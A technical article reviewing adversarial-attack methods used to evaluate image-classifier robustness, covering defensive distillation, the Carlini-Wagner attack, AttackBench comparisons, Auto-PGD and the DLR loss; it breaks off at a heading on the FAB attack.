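Proponents of distillation hoped that learning from probabilities would reduce overfitting, and with it the "blind spots" thought to contain adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner point out that the rival explanation, which attributes adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, gave less reason to expect distillation to help.

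A side effect of the fourth step stopped the earlier attacks. During training, the network's logits are divided by 100 before the softmax, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. At test time, the logits are no longer divided. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the logits for each image and found that this sum averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

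Suppose an ordinary network gives an image the logits (6, 4, 1), and its distilled counterpart gives (600, 400, 100). At temperature 1, the distilled network's probability for the second class is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores 0 for the second class and exactly 1 for the first. The slope of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is zero for both classes, so the rounding causes gradient masking.

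Several attacks failed for this reason, including the one by Szegedy and colleagues and DeepFool, which treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. Switching to the logit margin was enough to make Szegedy's attack work again, and dividing the logits by T before the softmax would also have restored its gradients.

The version of the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack that uses logits had a different problem. It treats a change in any logit as equally important. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack does not change the pixel, even though the network has no chance of predicting the least likely class. Larger logits make this flaw worse. The fast gradient sign method was the exception in that dividing the logits by T did not make it work again, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

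Carlini and Wagner had already broken defensive distillation once before they published the new attacks. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they modified the saliency attack to divide the logits by T, follow the gradients of the resulting probabilities, and rank pixels by a slightly different rule. On a distilled network, the modified attack reached its target class for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded only 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. This doesn't show that distillation makes a network weaker, since they had tuned the attack to the distilled one. They advised defenders to find out why an attack fails, because the reason may be superficial.

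### How much distillation helped

The Carlini-Wagner attack computes its loss from the logits, so the rounding in the softmax doesn't affect it. The search for c can adjust to the logits' larger scale. The attack found adversarial examples for 100% of images on the distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, in all three norms. The table gives the average distances for a random target class.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
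|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That is a fair description of the MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 distance rose by 82% and the L∞ distance by 77%, which are increases too large to dismiss. The conclusion is more reasonable when compared with the original claim that adversarial examples were nearly impossible to find, because the distilled network was still very easy to fool. An L2 change of 0.60, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by less than 3 of its 255 brightness steps.

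The table doesn't establish a real gain of 80% either. The distances are upper bounds, so some of the increase may come from the attack doing less well on the distilled network. The table also compares only one network of each kind and doesn't show how much the distance varies between training runs.

Papernot and colleagues had reported that their attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and saw the same decline with the saliency attack. With their own L2 attack, the average distance to adversarial examples had essentially no correlation with temperature (−0.05). A higher temperature therefore made the weaker attack fail more often without moving adversarial examples further away. The experiment does not explain the increase on CIFAR-10.

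### The transfer test

Adversarial examples made on an undefended network often transfer to a defended one, even if the two were trained on different images. Carlini and Wagner argue that any effective defence must therefore block transfer. They propose testing for transfer with the confidence parameter κ, which sets how far the target class's logit must exceed every other logit.

Carlini and Wagner first trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and made adversarial examples for one with κ between 0 and 40. The share that also fooled the other network rose roughly linearly with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. At that value, the first network gives the target class almost 500 million times the probability of any other class.

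The success rate also reached 100% when the second network was distilled, but only at κ = 40. This transfer test can expose gradient masking because it needs no gradients from the defended network. But raising κ also enlarges the change to the input, so an evaluator testing a claim at a particular ε has to check that the transferred examples stay within it.

Carlini and Wagner asked people who propose defences to test the defended network directly with a strong attack and to show that high-confidence examples do not transfer to it. They recommended their L2 attack for the direct test, arguing that a defence that stops it will also stop their L0 and L∞ attacks. This reasoning makes some sense for the L0 attack, which can't run without the L2 attack, but it doesn't apply to claims about particular perturbation sizes. A CIFAR-10 network could withstand every L2 change up to 0.5 and still fail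 under an L∞ change of 8/255, whose L2 size can be as large as 1.7.

Carlini and Wagner also based their case for the attack as a benchmark on its results against ordinary networks, where it found much smaller changes than earlier attacks. The average L2 distance to the easiest wrong class was 1.36 on MNIST, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.17 and 0.85, and on ImageNet 0.32 and 0.91. The L0 attack needed to change 13 pixels to reach a random target class on CIFAR-10, while the better version of the saliency attack needed 58. Only the L∞ results were close to those of earlier attacks. Carlini and Wagner describe their attacks in the abstract as "never worse" than earlier ones, but in the easiest-class comparison on CIFAR-10, a gradient sign attack with many small steps needed an L∞ change of 0.0078, compared with 0.0092 for theirs.

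### Ten detection methods

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect adversarial examples so that the system can reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten such methods from seven papers, all from roughly the previous year. Many of the methods missed adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Attacks with a loss function chosen for each method broke all ten, in both the white-box and the black-box setting. The detectors relied on properties that their designers thought were inherent in adversarial examples, but an attacker could produce examples without those properties.

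The weighted sum in the Carlini-Wagner attack is easy to extend in this way. An attacker can add a third term that is positive while the detector flags the image and zero once it does not:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) + b · g(x + δ)

Here g does for the detector what f does for the classifier, and b sets its weight. But the attacker has to work out a suitable g for each detector, and the obvious choice may not work if the detector has no useful gradients. The attack with its standard loss would have been enough against some of the ten detectors, but the study's overall result depended on changing the loss to suit the defence.

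By 2018 the attack was an established part of evaluations. Athalye and colleagues, for example, used its weighted-sum objective to test defences that claimed L2 robustness, and PGD for those that claimed L∞ robustness. They ran each attack for between 100 and 10,000 iterations, depending on how many it needed to converge.

### Weaknesses as a yardstick

The attack's success rate means little without the size of the changes it made, because Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful if the network predicted the target class, "no matter how much change was required". With no limit on the change, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so a sufficiently good attack should reach 100% on any classifier that ever predicts the target class. The 100% success rate on distilled networks showed that the attack did not suffer from gradient masking, but the evidence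 that those networks were fragile is how small the changes were.

In an extreme case from the *AttackBench* comparison by Cinà and colleagues, one library's version of the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack succeeded on 100% of images for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but scored 0.6% for how close its changes came to the smallest known ones. Its adversarial examples were nearly always very far from the original images. Cinà and colleagues use success without a distance limit only to check that an attack works, because a rate below 100% probably means something has gone wrong with it.

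Another drawback is that the attacks are slow. Carlini and Wagner estimated that their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though they reported that none of their attacks took more than a few minutes per image, which is no obstacle for a real attacker. They gave no exact times because the comparison would have been unfair: some of the programs processed hundreds of images at once on a graphics processor, and others did not.

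The Carlini-Wagner attack takes a lot of computation when an evaluator has thousands of images to test. In their comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner used 200,000 iterations on one image and one target, enough to run 20-step PGD on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Most evaluators won't do this for a routine test, so they cut the number of iterations, the search for c, the number of targets, or all three.

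Each of these cuts can make a network look more robust, and readers often can't judge the effect because the paper doesn't report the settings. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers that subtract one attention map from another. It used the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack to compare networks of different depths, and found that the deeper ones needed larger changes before the success rate reached 100%. Its description of the attack refers to a third-party implementation but omits the number of steps, the range for c and the value of κ.

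Their measure, the distance needed for 100% success, also depends entirely on the hardest image. If the attack does badly on one image out of thousands, that distance goes up even if the distances for all the others stay the same. A median or a full curve of robust accuracy against ε would be less sensitive to one such image.

### Two attacks called "C&W"

Many papers now use the name "C&W" for PGD with the untargeted margin loss in place of cross-entropy, a different attack that needs much less computation. It has a fixed ε and usually runs for a few dozen steps. It omits the original attack's constant c, tanh change of variables, Adam optimizer and search for the smallest change. Mądry and colleagues had already run PGD on this loss in 2017 and labelled the results "CW".

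*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small add-on module that rescales a network's internal activations. It reports robust accuracy under "C&W (with 30 steps under L∞ norm)", with ε = 8/255 and a step size of ε/10. These settings describe the PGD version of the attack, since the original L∞ attack has no ε to set and returns a distance. The table shows results for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, with and without the module.

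| Attack | Robust accuracy without the module | Robust accuracy with the module | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.5% | 57.0% | 9.5 points |
| "C&W", 30 steps | 48.2% | 52.3% | 4.1 points |
| AutoAttack | 44.3% | 47.3% | 3.0 points |

With less than a third of the steps, the margin loss removes more than half of the apparent gain under PGD with cross-entropy. But on the network without the module, it leaves accuracy slightly higher than PGD does, so it is not always the stronger attack. In both columns, it also leaves accuracy several points higher than AutoAttack does.

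The "C&W" test can even show the wrong direction of change in robustness. Gonçalves and colleagues tested an older add-on called CAS on the same network. CAS raised robust accuracy from 48.2% to 50.2% under "C&W" but lowered it from 44.3% to 43.4% under AutoAttack. Both attacks give upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the lower AutoAttack figures are the better estimates, and they don't support the claim that CAS helped.

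Because the two attacks share a name, it is easy to credit the faster version with the original's results. The evidence from 2016 comes from a long search for the smallest change, repeated with different values of c. It is of little use for judging 30 gradient sign steps at a fixed ε, although both attacks use the margin loss. A paper that gives an ε and a step size usually means the PGD version, and one that reports an average distance usually means the original. But the same paper can use both meanings. Takahashi and colleagues run the original attack in L2, but elsewhere give "CW" with ε of at most 8/255 as an example of a typical setting.

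### Later minimum-distance attacks

Researchers who still wanted the smallest change tried to find it with less computation by not running a full descent for each value of c. Three of the resulting attacks are widely available in software libraries.

DDN ("decoupled direction and norm") comes from the 2019 paper that had called Carlini-Wagner too slow for adversarial training. It does not use c. At each step it moves the image along the gradient, scaled to a standard length, and then puts the image at a set L2 distance from the original. If the network misclassifies the current image, the attack reduces that distance by a few per cent, and otherwise it increases it. The image therefore moves back and forth across the class boundary while the attack searches for a place where the boundary is closer to the original.

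FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack of 2021, extends this idea to L0, L1 and L∞. When the network still classifies the image correctly, FMN uses the logit margin and its gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary, and adjusts the permitted distance accordingly. ALMA, also from 2021, keeps a weighted sum like Carlini and Wagner's but updates the weight during a single descent, increasing it while the image is correctly classified and reducing it afterwards.

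Cinà and colleagues compared all of these under their limit of 2,000 passes through the network per image. Their score needs some explanation. They plot robust accuracy against ε for each attack and measure the area A under the curve. They do the same for the smallest distance that any of the attacks found for each image, which gives the area A*. The score is

(ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the distance by which the best attacks together have broken every image. In effect, each correctly classified image contributes ε₀ minus the distance found, or nothing if that distance is larger than ε₀.

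For example, if the smallest known distances for three images are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, then ε₀ = 1.0. An attack that finds distances of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.4 gets 0.7 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.1 out of a possible 0.8 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.3. It scores 85%, even though its distances are 50%, 20% and 40% too large. An attack can therefore score in the eighties and still considerably overestimate robustness.

The table shows L2 results for three of the five CIFAR-10 networks compared. One is an ordinary network. Network A had a form of adversarial training meant to generalise to unfamiliar attacks, and network B had adversarial training on a greatly enlarged dataset. The name after each attack is the software library.

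| Attack | Score, ordinary network | Score, network A | Score, network B | Success rate, network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0% | 97.9% | 96.6% | 100% |
| FMN, AdvLib | 97.5% | 93.7% | 96.4% | 100% |
| ALMA, AdvLib | 98.9% | 62.5% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, AdvLib | 96.0% | 81.3% | 94.4% | 99.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, Foolbox | 95.8% | 77.0% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, CleverHans | 95.5% | 95.2% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
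| Carlini-Wagner, ART | 84.8% | 88.6% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, Torchattacks | 65.3% | 44.8% | 84.4% | 72.9% |

The better implementations of the Carlini-Wagner attack are only a few points behind newer attacks on the ordinary network and on network B. The gap is wider when scores are averaged over all five networks. DDN averages 92.9% and FMN 90.8%, while the best Carlini-Wagner implementation, AdvLib's, averages about 82% and ranks roughly fifteenth among the 42 L2 implementations. Newer attacks are not necessarily reliable on every kind of network, however. ALMA had the highest score on network B but averages only about 76%, because it did badly on network A and on a network whose activation function masks gradients.

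Results differ more between libraries than between attacks. On network A, five versions of supposedly the same attack score from 44.8% to 95.2%. On network B, with no limit on the distance, the ART version found no adversarial example for 38.8% of images, and the Torchattacks version found none for 27.1%.

The two libraries seem to fail for different reasons. ART used all 2,000 passes, about three-quarters of them to compute gradients, so the limit probably hurt it. Torchattacks stopped after about 1,100 passes on average, well below the limit, so its fixed value of c is a likelier cause.

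The scores of implementations that often fail may be unreliable. On the ordinary network, a version of another attack that stopped after a single pass succeeded only 5.2% of the time but received a score of 66.2%, when the formula should give a score close to zero. The scores are easier to trust where nearly every attack succeeded, as on the ordinary network and network A.

The comparison isn't quite a test of the original attack either, because the search for c was shortened, all the attacks were untargeted, and the results don't include Carlini's own code. The *AttackBench* team also includes inventors of DDN, FMN and ALMA, three of the attacks compared. That is a reason to check the settings more than to distrust the distances, since the same rules applied to every attack and a smaller adversarial change is easy to verify.

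Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of the best attacks rescale the gradient, so that the length of a step doesn't depend on how steep the loss is, and that the top-ranked ones all change their step size as they run. Only a few use Adam. None of the attacks averaged 100% across the networks, so they suggested that combining several attacks gives a better estimate than any single attack. They also found that a fixed-budget attack could compete with attacks designed to find the smallest perturbation if it searched for the smallest ε at which it succeeded. Auto-PGD, which is part of AutoAttack, averaged 92.9% in L2 this way, the same as DDN.

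## Auto-PGD and the loss it maximises

PGD takes little compute and works well on many networks, but it sometimes overestimates robustness badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame its usual fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts its step size as it runs. They also designed a loss, the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), which doesn't depend on the overall scale of the logits. AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and once with a targeted form of DLR.

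### The trouble with a fixed step

Suppose the loss is highest when a certain pixel has the value 103. An attack that starts at 100 and moves 2 at a time will alternate between 102 and 104, never getting closer than 1. Smaller steps get closer, but they explore less of the allowed region, so the attack may settle on a poor solution near its starting point. The best step size also varies. In their earlier paper on a minimum-distance attack, Croce and Hein tried six step sizes for PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and settled on ε/10 for L∞, ε/4 for L2 and ε/2 for L1. In their 2020 comparison, which added momentum, ε/4 was most often best for L∞.

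A fixed step size also isn't adjusted to the budget, so PGD takes the same steps whether it has 20 iterations or 1,000. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on four robust networks, using seven step sizes. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, and those did no better in the end. A paper that reports 1,000 iterations therefore hasn't necessarily run a stronger test than one that reports 100.

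The third fault is that PGD keeps the same step size whether the loss is rising steadily or jumping up and down.

One remedy is to plan smaller steps in advance. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) suggests starting with the Adam optimiser, the margin loss and a step size of 0.1, then dividing the step size by ten halfway through the run and again at three-quarters. But the paper presents this only as a starting point, since the right schedule depends on the optimiser, the model and the dataset. The evaluator still has to tune the attack, and bad tuning will make the model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein wanted an attack that gives good results without tuning.

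### How Auto-PGD chooses its steps

Each iteration of Auto-PGD begins with an ordinary PGD step of size η and then mixes in some of the previous move. For L∞, the update is

z = Proj(xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + 0.75 · (z − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

The step size starts at η = 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, so a pixel value can cross from one end to the other in a single step. The momentum term, xₖ − xₖ₋₁, reduces how far one large step can reverse the previous one. Take a pixel value of 100 in the original image, with ε = 8, and start the attack there. The first step, which has no momentum, raises the value to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, plain PGD with the same step size would lower the value to 92. Auto-PGD lowers it by three-quarters of that distance, which is 12, and adds back a quarter of the previous move, which is 2, so the value becomes 98.

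Auto-PGD reviews the step size at checkpoints. With a budget of N iterations, checkpoint j comes at iteration pⱼ · N, rounded up, where p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22 and

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06)

Each interval is therefore 3% of the budget shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. For 100 iterations the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, and the checkpoints fall at 0, 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one after 0, the attack halves η if either of these conditions holds:

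1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
2. The attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

At iteration 22, for example, the attack halves its step size unless at least 17 of the 22 steps increased the loss. The other condition detects cycles. Suppose the loss repeatedly goes 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and back to 1.0. Three in four steps increase it, which just satisfies the 75% rule, but the loss never exceeds 1.3. The attack therefore also halves its step size if it kept the same size at the previous checkpoint and has found no new maximum since.

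Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step, it also returns to the image with the highest loss found so far. With smaller steps the attack searches a smaller area, so it makes sense to search around that image instead of the current one. With ε = 8/255, if the attack halves its step at every checkpoint, the step drops from 16/255 to 8/255 after iteration 22 and reaches 1/255 after iteration 70. If the loss keeps rising, the step may stay at 16/255 for much longer.

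The checkpoints are fractions of the iteration budget, so a longer run explores for longer. With 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint comes at iteration 220. Croce and Hein compared budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations on the same four networks. With larger budgets, the loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher. At every budget, Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum, and it nearly always gave a lower robust accuracy.

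Croce and Hein call the attack parameter-free. It contains several constants, such as 0.75 and 0.22, but they fixed these for all networks and datasets. Once the threat model and loss are chosen, the evaluator only has to set the number of iterations and, if restarts are used, the number of restarts.

### Large logits and the cross-entropy gradient

A better step size can't help if the gradient is zero. For an image with correct class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

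∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇ₓzᵢ, where the sum runs over the wrong classes i.

If the network is very confident in the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so all the coefficients are tiny. An L∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic the coefficients' size wouldn't matter. But if a computer rounds a value such as 10⁻³⁰ to zero, its sign is lost too.

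*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) works out when this happens in standard software. The software computes the correct class's probability, p_y, as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m measures how far the correct logit is ahead of all the others combined. In the usual 32-bit format, adding e⁻ᵐ to 1 makes no difference once m exceeds about 16.6, so the computed p_y is exactly 1 and the correct class's coefficient is exactly zero. The other coefficients don't reach zero until m is about 88, because the format can represent numbers near 0 that are far too small to change 1 when added to it.

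The table shows the effect of multiplying four logits by 10 and by 100, which doesn't change the network's prediction. The first logit is for the correct class. The margin loss here is the largest logit among the incorrect classes minus the correct class's logit, so the attack tries to increase it.

| Logits | Cross-entropy coefficient, correct class | Cross-entropy coefficient, second class | Margin loss |
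|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 7, 2, 1) | −0.048 | 0.047 | −3 |
| (100, 70, 20, 10) | 0 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | −30 |
| (1000, 700, 200, 100) | 0 | 0 | −300 |

In the middle row, the attack still pushes up the second class's logit but no longer pushes down the correct class's. In the last row, every coefficient rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow, as happened to earlier attacks on defensive distillation.

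Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy, trained with a method based on neural level sets. Six variants of PGD and Auto-PGD, all with cross-entropy, each left its robust accuracy at 78.94%, because nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Auto-PGD with the margin loss lowered the figure to about 40%. In another test, Croce and Hein kept cross-entropy but divided the logits by 10, 100 or 1,000 before running PGD. This made the attack much more effective without changing the network's predictions.

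An undefended network can also cause this problem. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacks classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. One of them, a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly marked and clearly empty bubbles, had learned this easy task with complete confidence. PGD's first gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 bubbles tested. When the training data also included ambiguous marks, this happened for 179 of the 1,000. The paper attributes the zeros to 32-bit arithmetic and to a less precise format that the PyTorch library uses for some calculations.

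Auto-PGD's adaptive step doesn't fix this problem either. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) tests a ballot classifier at an L∞ size of 255/255. At that size the attacker can turn any image into any other, so any classifier that outputs each of the two classes for at least one image must have a robust accuracy of 0%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy failed to reach 0%, even after extensive tuning.

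The margin loss contains no exponentials, so it avoids this kind of rounding. It does depend on scale, though, since multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies the loss and its gradient by 100. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could therefore still cause gradient masking in principle. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient would be affected only if the gradient became too large or too small for the number format, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

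### The Difference of Logits Ratio

Adding the same number to every logit, or multiplying every logit by the same positive number, doesn't change a network's prediction. Croce and Hein wanted a loss that these operations wouldn't change either. The margin loss is a difference between two logits, so an added number cancels. Multiplying the logits still scales the margin, so they divided it by another difference between logits, which scales by the same factor.

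The gap between the two largest logits would not work as the divisor. For a correctly classified image, that gap is the margin itself, so the ratio would always be −1 and the attack would have nothing to increase. Croce and Hein therefore use the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

Here π₁ is the class with the largest logit and π₃ the class with the third-largest. For the logits (10, 7, 2, 1), DLR is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 2) = −0.375. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −300/800, which is again −0.375, and leaves the gradient with respect to the image unchanged. DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the network classifies the image correctly, and is positive when a wrong class has the largest logit.

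DLR and the margin loss don't push the logits in the same direction. Taking the derivative of DLR with respect to each logit in the example gives these coefficients:

| | Correct class (10) | Second class (7) | Third class (2) | Fourth class (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.078 | 0.125 | −0.047 | 0 |

Maximising DLR also tends to lower the third-highest logit. Croce and Hein say this favours images where the top two classes are close together and well ahead of the third, which should help to change the decision. However, the loss can also rise without bringing the image any closer to misclassification. If the third logit falls from 2 to 1 and the others stay the same, DLR rises from −0.375 to −0.333, although the correct class still leads by 3.

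The targeted version aims at a chosen wrong class t:

Targeted DLR(x, y, t) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2)

The divisor now uses the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. With the original divisor, the numerator and divisor would be equal in an attack aimed at the third class, so the loss would stay at −1. With the new divisor, the loss in the example is −3/8.5 = −0.353 for the second class, −8/8.5 = −0.941 for the third and −9/8.5 = −1.059 for the fourth.

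Croce and Hein compared the untargeted and targeted versions on 36 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks. They ran the untargeted attack from five random starts, and the targeted attack once against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. The targeted attack gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of the 36 networks, in one case by 12.5 points. This may be partly because it used more iterations, 900 in total against 500 for the untargeted attack. On MNIST, the untargeted attack did better on six of nine networks despite using fewer iterations.

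DLR needs at least three classes and its targeted version at least four, because otherwise the logits in the divisor don't exist. Neither works for two-class problems such as the ballot classifiers, so *Busting the Paper Ballot* and the 2026 election paper both drop the divisor and call the result a modified DLR loss. This is just the margin loss, which avoids the zero gradients of cross-entropy but, unlike DLR, depends on the scale of the logits.

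### Auto-PGD against six versions of PGD

Croce and Hein tested Auto-PGD on 43 networks from published defences against L∞ attacks. The baselines were six variants of PGD, with and without momentum, at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Each attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. On each network, they compared Auto-PGD with the best of the six variants. This is a demanding test, because an evaluator with a new defence doesn't know in advance which variant will be best. The table gives PGD's averages for the variant with momentum and a step size of ε/4, which was most often the best.

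| Loss | Networks on which Auto-PGD beat all six | Average robust accuracy, PGD | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The choice of loss affected average robust accuracy more than the choice of steps. Auto-PGD improved on the best fixed setting by one or two points, while replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered Auto-PGD's average by 5.5 points. But three networks on which cross-entropy failed badly account for about three-fifths of that drop. On one of them, Auto-PGD left robust accuracy at 85.58% with cross-entropy and below 1% with either of the other losses.

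An evaluator has reason to keep cross-entropy, because it can be the best of the three losses on an ordinary adversarially trained network. For the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 44.56% with cross-entropy, about one point higher with the margin loss, and about one and a half points higher with DLR.

On average, DLR does slightly better than the margin loss, but only with Auto-PGD. With the fixed step of ε/4, the two are practically equal. Croce and Hein prefer DLR because its failures are less severe. With the best attack for each network, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The margin loss does better on, for example, the network trained with neural level sets, but the gap there depends heavily on the step size. Plain PGD with a step of ε/10 gave a robust accuracy of 40.4% with the margin loss and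 57.5% with DLR, but Auto-PGD reduced the DLR figure to about 44%.

Auto-PGD mostly did worse than PGD with a fixed step on networks where the largest fixed step, 2ε, worked best. The table compares Auto-PGD with PGD without momentum on two CIFAR-10 networks, using the cross-entropy loss. Feature scattering is a variant of adversarial training.

| Network | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | Auto-PGD |
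|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |

A step of 2ε was clearly the worst choice for PGD on the network by Mądry and colleagues, as on most others, but on the feature-scattering network it beat Auto-PGD by almost five points. Croce and Hein think that such defences distort the loss so much that following the gradient in small steps doesn't work, and that PGD with a step of 2ε acts as an "informed random search". This step sends each pixel value with a nonzero gradient to one end of its allowed range, so the attack moves between images at the extremes of that range and uses the gradient only to choose the next one.

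Auto-PGD starts with the same step size but halves it when the loss doesn't rise often enough, which is likely to happen in a random search. Its momentum may also weaken the attack. When Croce and Hein added momentum to PGD with a step of 2ε, robust accuracy on the feature-scattering network rose from 57.31% to 61.15%, close to the Auto-PGD result. In all the cases where large steps worked better, the full AutoAttack gave much lower robust accuracy than any version of PGD, because another of its component attacks is less affected by this kind of gradient masking.

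Croce and Hein also tested six networks trained for L2 robustness, on which the choice of loss made little difference. Auto-PGD beat all the PGD variants on four of the six with cross-entropy, five with the margin loss and four with DLR.

### Later changes to the loss and the steps

If large logits are what makes cross-entropy fail, an attack can rescale them and keep the loss. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, divide the logits by the gap between the two largest, treating that gap as a constant when they compute the gradient. They then multiply by a factor chosen afresh at each iteration to keep the important part of the gradient as large as possible. They tested five losses, including an earlier version of the rescaled loss with a fixed factor, on 30 networks. The attack was always a 100-step PGD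 with momentum whose step size shrinks smoothly from 2ε to almost nothing. These are three of the results on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.12% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16, clean accuracy 91.1% | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.95% |
| ResNet-18, fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% |

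Rescaling alone fixed cross-entropy on the neural level sets network. Rescaled cross-entropy also gave a lower robust accuracy than the margin loss on 29 of the 30 networks. DLR gave a higher robust accuracy than the margin loss on all 30, though usually by less than one point. This is consistent with Croce and Hein's finding that DLR fails less badly, because the 30 networks leave out several of the defences on which the margin loss had done worst.

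Yu and colleagues attribute the advantage of rescaling to smaller rounding errors. This explanation is convincing for the neural level sets network but less so for the others, where ordinary cross-entropy already works fairly well. Rescaling also changes how much weight the attack gives each wrong class. With logits of (10, 7, 2, 1), the third class has less than 1% of the total weight that cross-entropy gives to the wrong classes. Dividing the logits by 3, the gap between the top two, raises its share to about 14%. The attack then pushes towards several wrong classes at once, which could help even without rounding errors.

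In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) used both of Croce and Hein's losses, one after the other. On eight robust networks, untargeted DLR lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 to 4.9 points compared with cross-entropy. Targeted DLR lowered it by another 0.2 to 2.2 points but took five to eight times as long. Their simplest hybrid uses cross-entropy for Auto-PGD's initial gradient and DLR for the rest of the run. On a large CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 71.01% with this hybrid, compared with 73.48% for cross-entropy alone, 71.61% for DLR and 70.73% for targeted DLR.

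A second version of the hybrid adds a few early steps that push the image away from an unlikely class. It reached 70.74% on the same network, almost matching the targeted attack in about a seventh of the time. Reversing the simple hybrid's order, so that DLR came first and cross-entropy second, gave worse results on all eight networks.

*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) replaces Auto-PGD's step direction with one that combines the current gradient with earlier search directions. When both attacks used the DLR loss, the new attack succeeded on a larger share of images than Auto-PGD on all 64 networks tested.

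## The other attacks in AutoAttack and how the four are combined

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD. The other two are the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest change to the input that causes an error, and Square Attack, which makes random changes and needs only the network's outputs. Croce and Hein helped develop both in 2019. They combined all four attacks because a network that resists one kind of attack often fails against another.

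### FAB: following the class boundary

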